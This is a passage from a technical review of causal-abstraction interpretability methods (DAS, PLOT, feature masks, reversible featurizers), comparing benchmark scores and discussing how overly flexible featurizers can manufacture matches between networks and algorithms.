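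The letter is the easier variable to match because it is the model's output. Mueller and colleagues note that swapping the whole vector at the last token of the last layer must transfer the answer. At layer 24, close to the end, the whole-vector swap matched the algorithm on 97 to 99% of the calibration pairs. The more selective interventions scored slightly below this on new pairs. DAS scored lower still, possibly because it had to fit a subspace to only 200 pairs.

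The position is more informative about the methods, but an intervention can score well above zero on it without isolating the position. The test used only pairs on which the position changes. In some of these, the source keeps the letters A to D and rearranges the colours, so swapping the position gives the same result as copying the source's answer. If such pairs make up half the test, an intervention that only copies the answer letter scores about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, PLOT on principal components covers about half the distance to a perfect score, and full DAS covers more than four fifths. Pairs with new letters but an unchanged position would have directly distinguished swapping the position from copying the letter, since swapping the position should then leave the answer unchanged.

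The second stage of PLOT seems to have added little accuracy here. Across the five runs, swapping whole vectors at the layers chosen in the first stage scored an average of 0.74 for the position and 0.97 for the letter on the calibration pairs, or about 0.86 together. The final interventions on principal components scored 0.861 on the test pairs. Small differences between these scores are not meaningful because the pairs differ, but choosing the layer was evidently enough to get most of the accuracy. The second stage did make the intervention smaller. In one run it used 141 of 2,304 dimensions for the position and 282 for the letter. The sizes of the other interventions in that run suggest that PCA had kept 282 components in total, in which case the swap for the letter still copied all of them.

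### Where the time went

Full DAS on the multiple-choice task tried two variables, 26 layers and ten subspace sizes, so it trained 520 rotations. With the layer already chosen, DAS needed only 20. The serial runtime, the total time if every computation runs one after another, fell from 510 minutes to 25, and average IIA fell by two points. In binary addition, choosing the time step first cut the number of rotations from 60 to 15 and the runtime by a factor of 3.6, with no loss of accuracy. Most of the runtime of DAS in these experiments was therefore spent finding the site. A researcher with many processors could train the 520 rotations in parallel, so choosing the layer first would save less time. The reported times also leave out some repeated work, because some runs reused the results of a shared first stage.

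For the position variable, IIA fell from 0.92 to 0.88 when PLOT chose the layer. The whole-vector swap had favoured layer 19 over layer 17 in two of the five runs, which may explain part of the drop.

PLOT is less attractive without DAS. On both tasks where Chang and colleagues combined the two, the combination was faster and more accurate than any direct PLOT intervention. DBM on principal components also matched the best direct result on the multiple-choice task in less than a quarter of the time. PLOT avoids gradient descent but requires a large search over settings. The published grid for neurons has about 3,700 candidate sites when PLOT matches all layers at once and about 300 when it picks the layer first. Either way, step 3 then tests about 1,400 combinations of site size, $\beta$, $K$ and $\lambda$, each on 200 pairs. This is why picking the layer first only halved the runtime, even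 though it cut the number of sites more than tenfold.

Nor is it clear how much of the benefit comes from optimal transport. Chang and colleagues replaced it with two simpler rules in the two-stage version on neurons. One compares signatures by the angle between them. The other drops signatures and scores each site by its own IIA, which amounts to the brute-force search described at the start, applied first to layers and then to blocks:

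| Matching rule | Average IIA | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport, standard signature | 0.833 | 49 |
| Angle between signatures, standard signature | 0.800 | 16 |
| Optimal transport, KL signature | 0.862 | 41 |
| Angle between signatures, KL signature | 0.831 | 17 |
| Each site's own IIA | 0.853 | 24 |

Optimal transport scored about three points higher than the angle, with standard deviations between runs of roughly two to five points. Brute force scored higher than one version of optimal transport and slightly lower than the other, and took about half as long as either. Chang and colleagues present transport as one of several workable choices. They value it because it matches all variables together and can leave out irrelevant sites. They ran this comparison only for direct interventions. Since the first stage ranks just 26 layers, trying a whole-vector swap at each might guide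 DAS as well as transport does.

### Equal effects, different contents

The KL signature in that comparison records how strongly a swap changes the output, but not what the output changes to. With two stages, it did slightly better than the standard signature. With all layers matched at once, its IIA on neurons fell to 0.0085. A plausible reason is that a swap that wrecks the output and a swap that correctly changes C to B can have the same KL signature. When PLOT tests whole layers one by one, it can discard the harmful ones before the finer matching begins.

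Even a signature that records the complete output can't show what a site encodes. Suppose one site holds the carry and another holds both ones digits, which later layers use only to compute the carry. Swapping either site in full has the same effect on every pair, so their signatures are identical and PLOT has no basis for choosing between them. Swapping only part of a site can distinguish them, as it did for BERT in the entailment experiment.

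## On the same tasks, when does learning the features help?

Most papers on these methods use their own tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. The causal-variable track of Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it runs every method on the same models with the same base and source pairs. There, features trained on the algorithm's predictions help most when one vector holds several variables that must be changed separately. On the four tasks discussed here, features learned without those predictions never beat plain neurons by more than one point at the best layer.

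### What the benchmark compares

| Task | Variables | Training examples | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | position of the right answer; its letter | 110 | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B |
| ARC (Easy): school science questions with four options | the same two | 2,251 | Gemma, Llama |
| Two-digit addition | carry | 34,400 | Gemma, Llama |
| RAVEL: facts about cities | continent, country, language | 100,000 | Gemma, Llama |

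The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) organised a competition on the benchmark, and the sizes come from their report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Each example comes with fixed source inputs, so no method can choose easier swaps. Entrants submit a featurizer, its inverse and a list of features, which the organisers score on questions the entrants can't see.

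Each layer's score comes from the best of a few fixed token positions. The benchmark reports two IIA scores, one for the best layer and one averaged over all layers. The best-layer score shows whether swapping the features has the effect the algorithm predicts anywhere in the network, and the average shows how widely it does. A higher average isn't always better, because if a network first computes a variable in layer 15, a method that seems to find it in layer 5 is probably picking up something else.

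### The position and the letter

These are the percentage scores for the colour questions in Gemma. The three masks all use the same selection method, desiderata-based masking (DBM), so only the features differ between those rows. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* later added the random subspaces.

| Features swapped | Position, best layer | Position, average | Letter, best layer | Letter, average |
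|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Whole vector | 77 | 44 | 100 | 61 |
| Neurons, chosen by a mask | 84 | 63 | 99 | 84 |
| Principal components, chosen by a mask | 81 | 52 | 96 | 57 |
| SAE features, chosen by a mask | 65 | 51 | 90 | 73 |
| DAS | 93 | 77 | 97 | 95 |

Finding the site is enough for the letter. Copying the last token's whole vector near the end of the network copies the answer and scores 100%, so no choice of features can do better.

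For the position, however, whether learning the features helps depends on the layer. Copying the whole vector is enough at a layer where the vector holds only the position. At a later layer, the vector also holds the source's letter, so copying all of it pushes the answer towards that letter, even if the base uses different letters for its options. The experimenter then needs the right features to move the position without the letter. Whole-vector swaps reach only 77% in Gemma and 68% in Llama, so none of the places tested in these two models seems to hold only the position.

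Qwen apparently has such a place, where the whole vector scores 99% for the position and every other method scores 99 or 100%. So whether learning the features helps depends on how the particular network arranges its variables, not just on the task.

In the position column, a random subspace scores 33% in every model, on both the colour and the science questions. This is probably because a third of the pairs have the right answer in the same position in both inputs, so a swap that changes nothing still counts as correct on those pairs. Chang and colleagues criticise this mixing of pairs because it makes the scores harder to interpret. Measured from the 33% baseline, the whole vector covers about two thirds of the distance to a perfect score, neurons three quarters and DAS nine tenths.

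The three-point gap between neurons and principal components is small. It would amount to about four test pairs if each pair were worth 0.8 points, as in a later run at one site. The SAE's deficit is harder to attribute to noise, because the SAE scores below even the whole vector. This is probably because the SAE's reconstruction error stays with the base, so no mask over its features can reproduce the whole-vector swap. That may also explain why the SAE reaches only 90% for the letter. Chang and colleagues found the same order for the position (DAS, neurons, principal components, SAE) on a larger set of questions, so the ranking is probably not due to this dataset's small size.

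A shortage of data may have hurt PCA more than the other methods. PCA can't find more directions than it has vectors to fit, and 110 questions supply few vectors for a space of 2,304 dimensions. If Mueller and colleagues kept only the directions PCA could find, every swap left the rest of the base's activation unchanged. The science questions, which have about twenty times as many examples, support this explanation. On them, the average for the letter with principal components rises from 57 to 78% in Gemma and from 65 to 84% in Llama, while the scores for neurons hardly change. This isn't proof, because the tasks also differ in other ways. Even with more data, PCA does only about as well as neurons at the best layer, scoring 81 against 80% for the position in Gemma and 83 against 82% in Llama.

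### City attributes and carries

RAVEL tests the same need for separation more severely, because a swap has to change one attribute of a city without changing the other two. Copying the whole vector usually changes all three. These are the best-layer scores, averaged over the three attributes for the cities, beside those for the carry:

| Features swapped | Cities, Gemma | Cities, Llama | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
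|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 58 | 57 | 35 | 45 |
| Neurons, chosen by a mask | 65 | 68 | 43 | 58 |
| Principal components, chosen by a mask | 60 | 62 | 44 | 56 |
| SAE features, chosen by a mask | 62 | 62 | 44 | 55 |
| DAS | 74 | 72 | 35 | 65 |

DAS leads on every attribute in both models, but the size of its lead varies. In Gemma it beats neurons by 14 points for continent, 12 for language and only 2 for country. Country is also DAS's lowest-scoring attribute in both models. One possible reason is that changing a city's country while keeping its continent and language often produces a combination that no real city has, so training did little to make the model store the three independently.

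The carry scores are weak throughout. A random subspace gets 26% in both models, and no method in the table gets above 44% in Gemma. Scores are higher in Llama, at 65% for DAS and 58% for neurons. These scores can't show whether either model has a carry variable. They also differ between versions of the benchmark paper. The numbers here are from the latest version, which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* could reproduce from the published code.

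DAS scored 35% on the test in Gemma, 8 points below neurons. This is odd because, on the training pairs, the best subspace can't do worse than the best set of neurons of the same size. With 34,400 training examples, overfitting is not the obvious explanation. The subspace may have been too small, or training may have stopped at a poor one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reached 46% in Gemma with a subspace of the same size as DAS's, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Because Mueller and colleagues left the training settings largely untuned, a low DAS score is weak evidence that no good subspace exists.

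### A better basis, or better use of the labels?

DAS can swap along any direction, and it uses the algorithm's predictions to choose the directions. A mask uses those predictions only to select from a list of features fixed beforehand. So DAS's nine-point lead over the neuron mask for the position in Gemma could mean that the model stores the position along directions that combine several neurons. It could also mean that gradient descent does better when it can adjust tens of thousands of continuous parameters than when it can adjust only one mask entry per neuron.

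PCA also rotates the vector, and a mask trained on the labels then picks from its axes, but the result is no better than picking neurons, so rotation alone is not enough. Unlike PCA, DAS uses the labels to choose the rotation. The two explanations coincide on this point, because a "better" basis here means one that agrees better with the labels.

One test is to freeze the learned directions and try them on inputs unlike those used to find them. Directions that merely fit the training labels should fail. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* ran this test on the position at layer 17 of Gemma by changing the symbols in front of the four options. The frozen subspaces moved the position on 100% of pairs when both the base and the source used lowercase letters, and on 92 to 96% when the source used digits and the base kept the original letters. DAS, trained for the same number of steps, behaved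 like the paper's own method. This is fairly good evidence that the subspace represents the position independently of the letters.

When the base contained digits, however, success fell to 45–49%, although Gemma answers 95% of such questions correctly. Gemma apparently reaches the answer some other way when the options contain digits. A match on the original questions would not have revealed this.

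The same paper also measured which part of the supervision matters. Its method trains a subspace as DAS does, but without running an algorithm to get the label. Instead, the researcher lists the possible answers and specifies how the source should change the base's answer. For the position, the possible answers are the prompt's letters in order. Suppose that, on the source, the model gives the second letter a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three 0.05. Dividing by their sum of 0.85 gives about 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. Training then pushes the model's output on the base, after the swap, towards the source's distribution over positions.

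At layer 17 the researchers varied the target and the pairing separately, and averaged over three seeds:

| How bases and sources were paired | Target from the model's own probabilities | Target from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| As in the benchmark | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Same bases and sources, pairs shuffled | 89.9 | 90.1 |

The variety of sources mattered more than the algorithm's answers or the careful pairing, both of which made little difference. With the model's own probabilities, the score dropped to 84.2 when the researchers drew the sources from the same 108 questions that served as bases, and rose to 90.8 when they used all 383 available questions. But in all these runs, training adjusted the subspace to make the swap produce the desired output. The experiment therefore shows that DAS doesn't depend on having the algorithm's exact labels, but not how much of its lead over masks would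 remain if the basis were chosen without using the output.

Another result from the same site hints that it may matter which part of the method is supervised. The researchers trained a small controller to compute a change inside a frozen subspace that would produce a requested answer, instead of copying from a source. The controller succeeded on 82% of requests in a DAS subspace, 84% in a subspace of principal components of the same size, and 34% in a random one. PCA therefore no longer trailed DAS once the controller was trained on outputs. Training the subspace and controller together raised success to 95%. This result covers only steering at one site in one model, and a good subspace for steering may not be a good one for swaps.

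### When a part does more than the whole

Gemma's letter column is also puzzling, because DAS, which copies only part of the vector, averages 95% over the layers, while copying the whole vector averages 61%. No layer exceeds 97% for DAS, so DAS must be close to that at most layers, including layers where copying the whole vector often fails.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain such cases with a short decomposition. Measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, and let $w$ be the gradient of that quantity with respect to the hidden vector. With $R$ holding the directions that DAS swaps, as before, the effect of copying the whole vector is, to first order,

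$$w^{\top}(h_s - h_b) = w^{\top}RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b) + w^{\top}(I - RR^{\top})(h_s - h_b)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the swapped part, and the second is the effect of the rest. The swapped part can raise the log odds more than copying everything does only if the rest lowers them. For example, if copying everything raises the log odds by 4 and the learned part alone raises them by 10, the rest must lower them by 6.

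There is a good reason to expect that for the position, because the rest of the vector can include the source's letter, which pushes towards the wrong answer, and the method is meant to leave that letter behind. For the letter, the swap should produce the source's answer, so it's less clear why anything in the source's vector should work against it. The source may contain other things that disrupt the later layers. But cross-entropy also rewards DAS for raising the target's probability further, even when the swap already has as much effect as changing the whole prompt, so training favours directions whose effect the rest of the vector would normally cancel.

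Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with copying the whole vector just before the output, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. When Llama-3.2-3B had to name a city's language, the DAS direction had a larger effect than the whole vector on all 100 test pairs. On sentences from movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, its effect was three times as large on average. They then replaced the cross-entropy loss in DAS with a squared error whose target was the effect of replacing the prompt. This brought the effect of DAS close to the target across fourteen models. Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole vector at most sites, including some where copying the whole vector had no significant effect. Switching to squared error removed most of this excess.

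This makes DAS's layer average of 95% poor evidence that Gemma holds the letter at nearly every layer. Best-layer scores for the letter are less affected, because swapping the whole vector already works there. IIA makes the problem harder to see because it depends only on which answer scores highest, so a swap that barely produces the source's answer counts the same as one that overshoots by a factor of three.

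### Later results on the same track

The 2025 competition brought two new methods to this track, both from one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, and both extensions of DAS. The "non-linear" method passes the features through a small neural network when it mixes the base with the source. The "orthogonal" method uses only a tanh function at that step, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The team entered no results for Gemma and left other cells empty. These are best-layer scores:

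| Variable and model | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Country, Llama | 64 | 79 | 78 |
| Language, Llama | 70 | 79 | 79 |
| Position, Llama | 91 | – | 94 |
| Position, Qwen | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Letter, Qwen | 95 | 98 | 98 |
| Carry, Llama | 65 | 65 | – |

Arad and colleagues report significant gains across tasks and models, but most of the improvement is on city attributes, and there is none on the carry. The small neural network added almost nothing to the plain tanh. They warn that a flexible featurizer may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls.

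That warning applies most clearly to a featurizer that stays non-linear during the test. The non-linear method is described as using its small network only in training. If so, the swap that the benchmark scores should be an ordinary linear one. The 14-point gain on countries would then show that there was a better subspace than the one the original DAS run found, but it would not be evidence that Llama stores countries non-linearly. This reading is tentative because the description leaves the exact procedure somewhat unclear.

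*Programmable Semantic Interventions* also suggests that the original DAS scores understate what DAS can do. For the position variable in the science questions, Llama's published scores are 82% with neurons, 83% with principal components and 84% with DAS, so learning the features seems to help very little. The paper's newer method reached 92% with a subspace of the same size, but it had a larger pool of data and more training steps. When the researchers gave DAS the same data and number of steps, the two methods performed about equally well. Neurons and principal components might also improve with more training, so the true lead of learned features could be larger or smaller than the published scores suggest. On RAVEL, the newer method scored below DAS for every variable, which the researchers attribute to the model spreading its probability thinly over the listed answers.

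In their last experiment on the science questions, the researchers trained one subspace on the answer key and another on Gemma's own probabilities. Gemma gets about a fifth of the training questions wrong, so training on the answer key sometimes requires the swap to produce a right answer that the source's vector may not contain. The researchers then tested both subspaces on 111 pairs whose source question Gemma answers wrongly. The subspace trained on the answer key transferred Gemma's actual answer on 72% of the pairs, and the one trained on Gemma's probabilities did so on 86%. On the benchmark's score, which includes only questions that the model gets right, the subspace trained on the answer key was slightly ahead, at 71.5 against 70.0.

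## Can a powerful featurizer create the match it reports?

A non-linear featurizer can bend the axes of a hidden vector as well as rotate them, so it can isolate variables that no rotation can, such as $a$ in the network with neurons $b$ and $ab$. But it can also carry out part of the algorithm itself, in which case a swap gives the predicted answer because of the featurizer rather than the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that an unrestricted featurizer can do this for nearly any network and any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, featurizers of ordinary size often did it too.

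### A variable that nothing reads

A small circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows how this can happen. The circuit takes four bits and decides whether the first pair and the last pair are alike, meaning that the bits are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. It computes two intermediate values. The first, $d_1$, is 1 if the first two bits are equal, and the second, $d_2$, is already the final answer. The output copies $d_2$ and $d_1$ is not used, so changing $d_1$ alone has no effect.

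We can also describe the same circuit by $b_1 = d_1$ and a new value $b_2$, which is 1 if $d_1 = d_2$ and 0 otherwise. This description is invertible, because we can recover $d_2$ from $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $b_2$ is 1 exactly when the last two bits are equal. If all four bits are equal on the base, every value there is 1. If the first two bits differ on the source, $b_1 = 0$ there. Copying $b_1$ from the source and holding $b_2$ at 1 gives $(b_1, b_2) = (0, 1)$, which converts back to $d_1 = 0$ and $d_2 = 0$. The output changes from 1 to 0, as it would in an algorithm that compares each pair separately and then compares the results.

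The paper uses the circuit to illustrate that one system can have several equally valid sets of variables. But the swap works only because the conversion back rewrites $d_2$. The conversion, not the circuit, performs the final comparison of $b_1$ with $b_2$.

Philosophers ran into a similar problem decades ago. Under an early proposal, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states preserves the steps. According to the same paper, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this condition was too easy to satisfy, and David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also stand in the right causal relations. Interchange interventions test for causal relations, but they don't avoid the problem if the featurizer can define the parts without restriction.

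### A lookup table that passes every swap

With enough freedom, the featurizer doesn't even need a simple rule. Take the two-neuron network with $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = a - b$, which answers "equal" when $h_1$ is further from zero than $h_2$. Here is an algorithm that this network plainly doesn't follow. Its variable $X$ is 1 if both inputs are 1, and it answers "equal" if $X = 1$ or if both inputs are −1. It gets all four inputs right, but it makes odd predictions about swapping $X$:

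| Base | Source 1: (1, 1) | Source 2: (1, −1) | Source 3: (−1, 1) | Source 4: (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1, 1) | equal | unequal | unequal | unequal |
| 2: (1, −1) | equal | unequal | unequal | unequal |
| 3: (−1, 1) | equal | unequal | unequal | unequal |
| 4: (−1, −1) | equal | equal | equal | equal |

No rotation can reproduce this table. Inputs 1 and 4 have the hidden vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$. If we swap the component along any direction from 4 into 1, and separately from 1 into 4, the two results are opposites, $h'$ and $-h'$. The network gives the same answer for both, but the algorithm gives "unequal" for the first and "equal" for the second.

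An unrestricted featurizer can create the match it reports. Suppose it sends the hidden vector of input $n$ to the features $(n, n)$, and the first feature stands for $X$. Copying that feature from source $s$ into base $b$ gives $(s, b)$. When $s$ and $b$ differ, no input has these features, so we can choose which hidden vector they convert back to. We look up the required answer in the table and pick an unused hidden vector for which the network gives that answer. For source 4 and base 1 the answer is "unequal", so $(4, 1)$ can convert to $(0, 3)$. For source 1 and base 4 it is "equal", so $(1, 4)$ can convert to $(3, 0)$. Each of the other ten mixed pairs gets its own unused vector, which keeps the map invertible, and IIA is 100%.

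The network contributes only its last step, which turns a vector such as $(0, 3)$ into "unequal". The featurizer supplies everything related to $X$.

The theorem extends this construction to infinitely many inputs and to algorithms with variables in several layers. It says that any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, for all swaps that copy values from real inputs, provided that:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
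- No two inputs share a hidden state at any layer. Otherwise the featurizer couldn't tell them apart.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it, without a tie. The featurizer needs somewhere to send each swapped state.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, one coordinate each, with a coordinate to spare in every layer. The spare coordinate records what the base was.
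- The network solves the task. If nobody swaps anything, the featurizer converts the vector there and back unchanged, and the answer is the network's own.

There are always enough values for the construction. Each coordinate must hold a different number for every input, and there are more real numbers than inputs. A slight change to a hidden vector also leaves the network's top answer the same, so a whole region of vectors is available for each answer.

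The paper argues these assumptions are mild. It proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states, if we treat the weights as exact real numbers. The third assumption can fail, because some language models have tokens that are never the most likely output, but the paper cites work suggesting this is rare.

The problem comes from the free choice of coordinates. When the components are fixed in advance, swaps can rule explanations out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a small example in which two components, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The output could be explained by $A$ alone, by $B$ alone, or by both. If the base input is 0 and the source input is 1, copying $A$ from the source run into the base run changes the output to 1. This rules out the explanation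 with $B$ alone, which predicts that the output stays 0. Copying $B$ rules out $A$ alone in the same way.

### Can training find such a map?

The theorem only says that a suitable map exists. To find out whether gradient descent can learn one, the researchers kept the DAS training procedure and replaced the rotation with a reversible network. Each layer of a reversible network splits the vector into two halves, $u$ and $v$, and computes

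$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u')$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. Subtracting $G(u')$ from $v'$ recovers $v$, and subtracting $F(v)$ from $u'$ then recovers $u$, so the layer is invertible whatever $F$ and $G$ are. Adding layers or widening $F$ and $G$ makes the map more flexible.

The first test used a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the familiar task of comparing two pairs of objects. With an orthogonal matrix as the featurizer, IIA for the two relations fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher would normally take that drop as evidence about where the network stores the relations. With a ten-layer reversible network as the featurizer, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so that evidence disappeared. In the best of five runs, the most flexible featurizers also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights, where guessing gives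 about 50%.

The same featurizer failed on an algorithm whose only variable is the identity of the first object. IIA stayed near 50%, apparently contradicting the theorem. The researchers checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same hidden state, so the hidden states still contained the information. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the featurizer could memorise them, exceeding 99% IIA, but it never got above 55% on the full training set.

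Distances between hidden states suggest why. In the third layer, the closest two inputs with the same values for both relations were about 0.0003 apart, and the closest two with different values were about 0.015 apart. The corresponding distances between raw inputs were 0.085 and 0.16. The trained network had moved inputs that differ only in which objects they contain very close together, so a featurizer would have to magnify tiny differences to separate them again.

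### Networks whose algorithm is known

A network that works well but follows a different algorithm from the one tested is a more worrying case than a random network. To study this case, the researchers used a task with three pairs of objects. The task is to decide whether the second pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. Here $p$, $q$ and $r$ stand for whether the first, second and third pairs match. One algorithm computes ($p$ and $q$) and ($q$ and $r$), then checks whether either is true. The other computes $q$ and, separately, ($p$ or $r$), then checks whether both are true.

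They trained two networks, one to follow each algorithm, by swapping the values of fixed blocks of neurons during training and correcting the answers. With an orthogonal featurizer, the algorithm each network had learned scored about 100% from the second layer on. In that layer, the other algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With a ten-layer reversible network as the featurizer, the two algorithms scored almost the same in the first network, and both scored 100% in the second.

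The featurizer must be adding something in the second network, which had learned to store two variables, $q$ and ($p$ or $r$). Suppose that only the first two pairs match on one source, and only the last two match on another. Both stored variables are true on both sources. But ($p$ and $q$) is true on the first source and false on the second, so copying it into a base where nothing matches should give "yes" from the first and "no" from the second. To get both right, the featurizer has to use leftover traces of the objects, which later layers had learned to ignore, and turn them into a change that those layers respond to.

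I think this experiment is the paper's strongest evidence because the right answer is known and the network performs the task almost perfectly.

### Language models that can't do the task

The paper also tested Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's only variable is whether the giver is named first or second. Copying its value from a sentence where the first person named is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

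Of four models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the larger two learned the task. The researchers still matched the algorithm to all four by using a reversible network at the middle layer. The match was perfect for all four before they were trained, and training made it worse for the two smallest. The researchers suggest that these small models end up with hidden vectors that all point in similar directions, which makes the inputs harder to tell apart.

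In snapshots of the largest model, less flexible featurizers could reach high IIA as training went on. The model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer featurizer gave near-perfect IIA at every snapshot, including the untrained one. Featurizers with one or two layers reached that level only as training went on. The IIA of linear featurizers rose roughly with the model's accuracy and came close to that level only at the end. It sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even linear featurizers may have learned part of the task.

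The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the matches with failing models need another explanation. A plausible one is that a swap between two different sentences almost always creates a mixture that no sentence produces, and the featurizer can map that mixture to any vector. It has to return the original vector, and with it the model's own wrong answer, only when source and base are the same sentence. Running the network without a swap and checking whether it agrees with the algorithm therefore exposes these cases. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues applies a similar check by excluding models that often get a task wrong. Running without a swap doesn't help with the networks trained on a known algorithm, which were more than 99.9% accurate.

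A failure to find a match can also mislead. For the smallest untrained model, the featurizer's loss stayed flat between training steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. Going by the published settings, the run lasted about 7,800 steps, so stopping three quarters of the way through would have suggested that no match existed. In one of five retrained copies of the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers found no good match even though the model had learned the task. They suspect that the featurizer was poorly optimised.

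### Controls from earlier work

This concern predates reversible featurizers. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) benchmark interpretability methods on linguistic tasks. They point out that DAS is the only method they compare that trains on the effect of its own interventions. They also cite a 2023 result by Wu and colleagues, in which a variant of DAS had a substantial effect even on a model with random weights, and even with irrelevant words as the labels.

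Arora and colleagues add control tasks to measure how much of the effect comes from the method's flexibility. If a swap should change the next word from "he" to "she", the control keeps the same two groups of sentences but replaces those labels with "dog" and "give". There is no reason to expect a model to link a subject's gender to those words, so success on the control measures what the method can produce by itself. They define the method's selectivity as its effect on the real task minus its effect on the control.

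They adapted the idea from Hewitt and Liang, who proposed it for probes in 2019. Because a flexible probe can do the computing itself, researchers disagreed for years about how powerful a probe should be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists several proposals. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the accuracy a probe could achieve by memorising arbitrary labels. Pimentel and colleagues plotted a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and Voita and Titov measured how briefly one could describe the labels with the probe's help. Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels. According to the paper, none of these settled the matter, and interventions now have the same problem they were supposed to solve.

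Selectivity works only for methods of limited power. A featurizer like the one in the theorem would succeed completely on both the real task and the control, so its selectivity would be zero even for a variable that the network uses. The reversible featurizer gave a similar result in the networks trained on a known algorithm. The difference between the true algorithm's score and the rival's was close to zero, although the true algorithm was built into the network.

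### What a ban on non-linear featurizers would miss

Allowing only linear featurizers, the obvious response, can hide a network's mechanism. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found such a case in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. They first hypothesised that each position would have its own linear subspace, but this was false for the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 neurons.

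Those networks distinguished the positions by magnitude. A one-number version shows the principle. Let two tokens $t_1$ and $t_2$ each be 1 or −1, and store them as

$$h = t_1 + 0.1\,t_2$$

If both tokens are 1 on the base and −1 on the source, then $h$ is 1.1 on the base and −1.1 on the source. Swapping only the first token should give −0.9. A linear method has only one coordinate to swap, so it can produce only 1.1 or −1.1. A method designed for the two scales can read $t_1$ from the sign of $h$, subtract it, read $t_2$ from the sign of what remains, and rebuild $h$ with a new $t_1$. Csordás and colleagues call such layered codes "onion" representations, because any direction through the space cuts across several layers. Interventions designed for that code could change individual tokens where linear ones failed. Networks with 128 neurons or more did learn a separate linear subspace for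 each position.

This result doesn't justify using arbitrary featurizers. The successful intervention assumed that the networks stored the tokens in a particular kind of code, and it would have failed otherwise. A general reversible network could succeed with almost any code, so its success is much weaker evidence of how the tokens are stored.

Other examples of non-linear encoding may not need a non-linear featurizer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside a language model. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so DAS can transfer the day by swapping the whole plane, as long as the plane encodes nothing else that matters. Small recurrent networks remain the clearer counterexample, but they are very different from the language models that most of this research is about.

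### Can complexity or generalisation decide?

A researcher who doesn't want to fix the featurizer in advance could try several and report how IIA rises with their complexity. The Pythia snapshots suggest that this curve is informative, since much simpler featurizers became sufficient as the model learned the task. But it is hard to decide how much complexity a gain in IIA justifies. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no principle for this, and says that researchers who can't assume linear encoding may have to make the trade-off anyway.

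There is also no single scale of complexity. In a network trained normally on the three-pair task, linear featurizers gave higher IIA to the algorithm that computes $q$ and ($p$ or $r$) than to the other algorithm, particularly in the later layers. With one-layer reversible networks, the other algorithm scored higher in the second layer. Its IIA was close to perfect even when $F$ and $G$ had only four hidden units, while the first algorithm's IIA never became perfect at any width tested. The researchers hypothesize that the network first encoded the other algorithm's variables linearly and later moved to a non-linear code.

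Testing generalisation looks more promising at first. In the main Pythia experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but names did. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with complex featurizers. For the trained model, the reversible network still gave a perfect match and a linear featurizer did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that had not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that questions about what a system computes are best studied through generalisation and prediction.

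However, false matches can also generalise to new inputs. In the tasks that compare objects, each object is a list of random numbers, so almost every object in the test set is new to the featurizer. The reversible networks still exceeded 80% on untrained networks and matched the wrong algorithm perfectly. A likely reason is that a featurizer can learn a rule for comparing nearby lists of numbers and apply it to any new list, whereas the vectors of an unseen name in an untrained language model follow no pattern it could have learned. A test on new inputs is therefore weaker when those inputs are similar to the old ones. A real match may also fail on some inputs, as the frozen subspaces in Gemma did when the options in the base were labelled with digits.

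### Limiting the map

Most researchers still limit the featurizer, but in different ways. DAS allows rotations, which leave all distances between hidden states unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible matrix, which can also stretch and skew the axes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. This last restriction matters because an unrestricted invertible matrix can magnify a tiny difference between hidden states by any amount.

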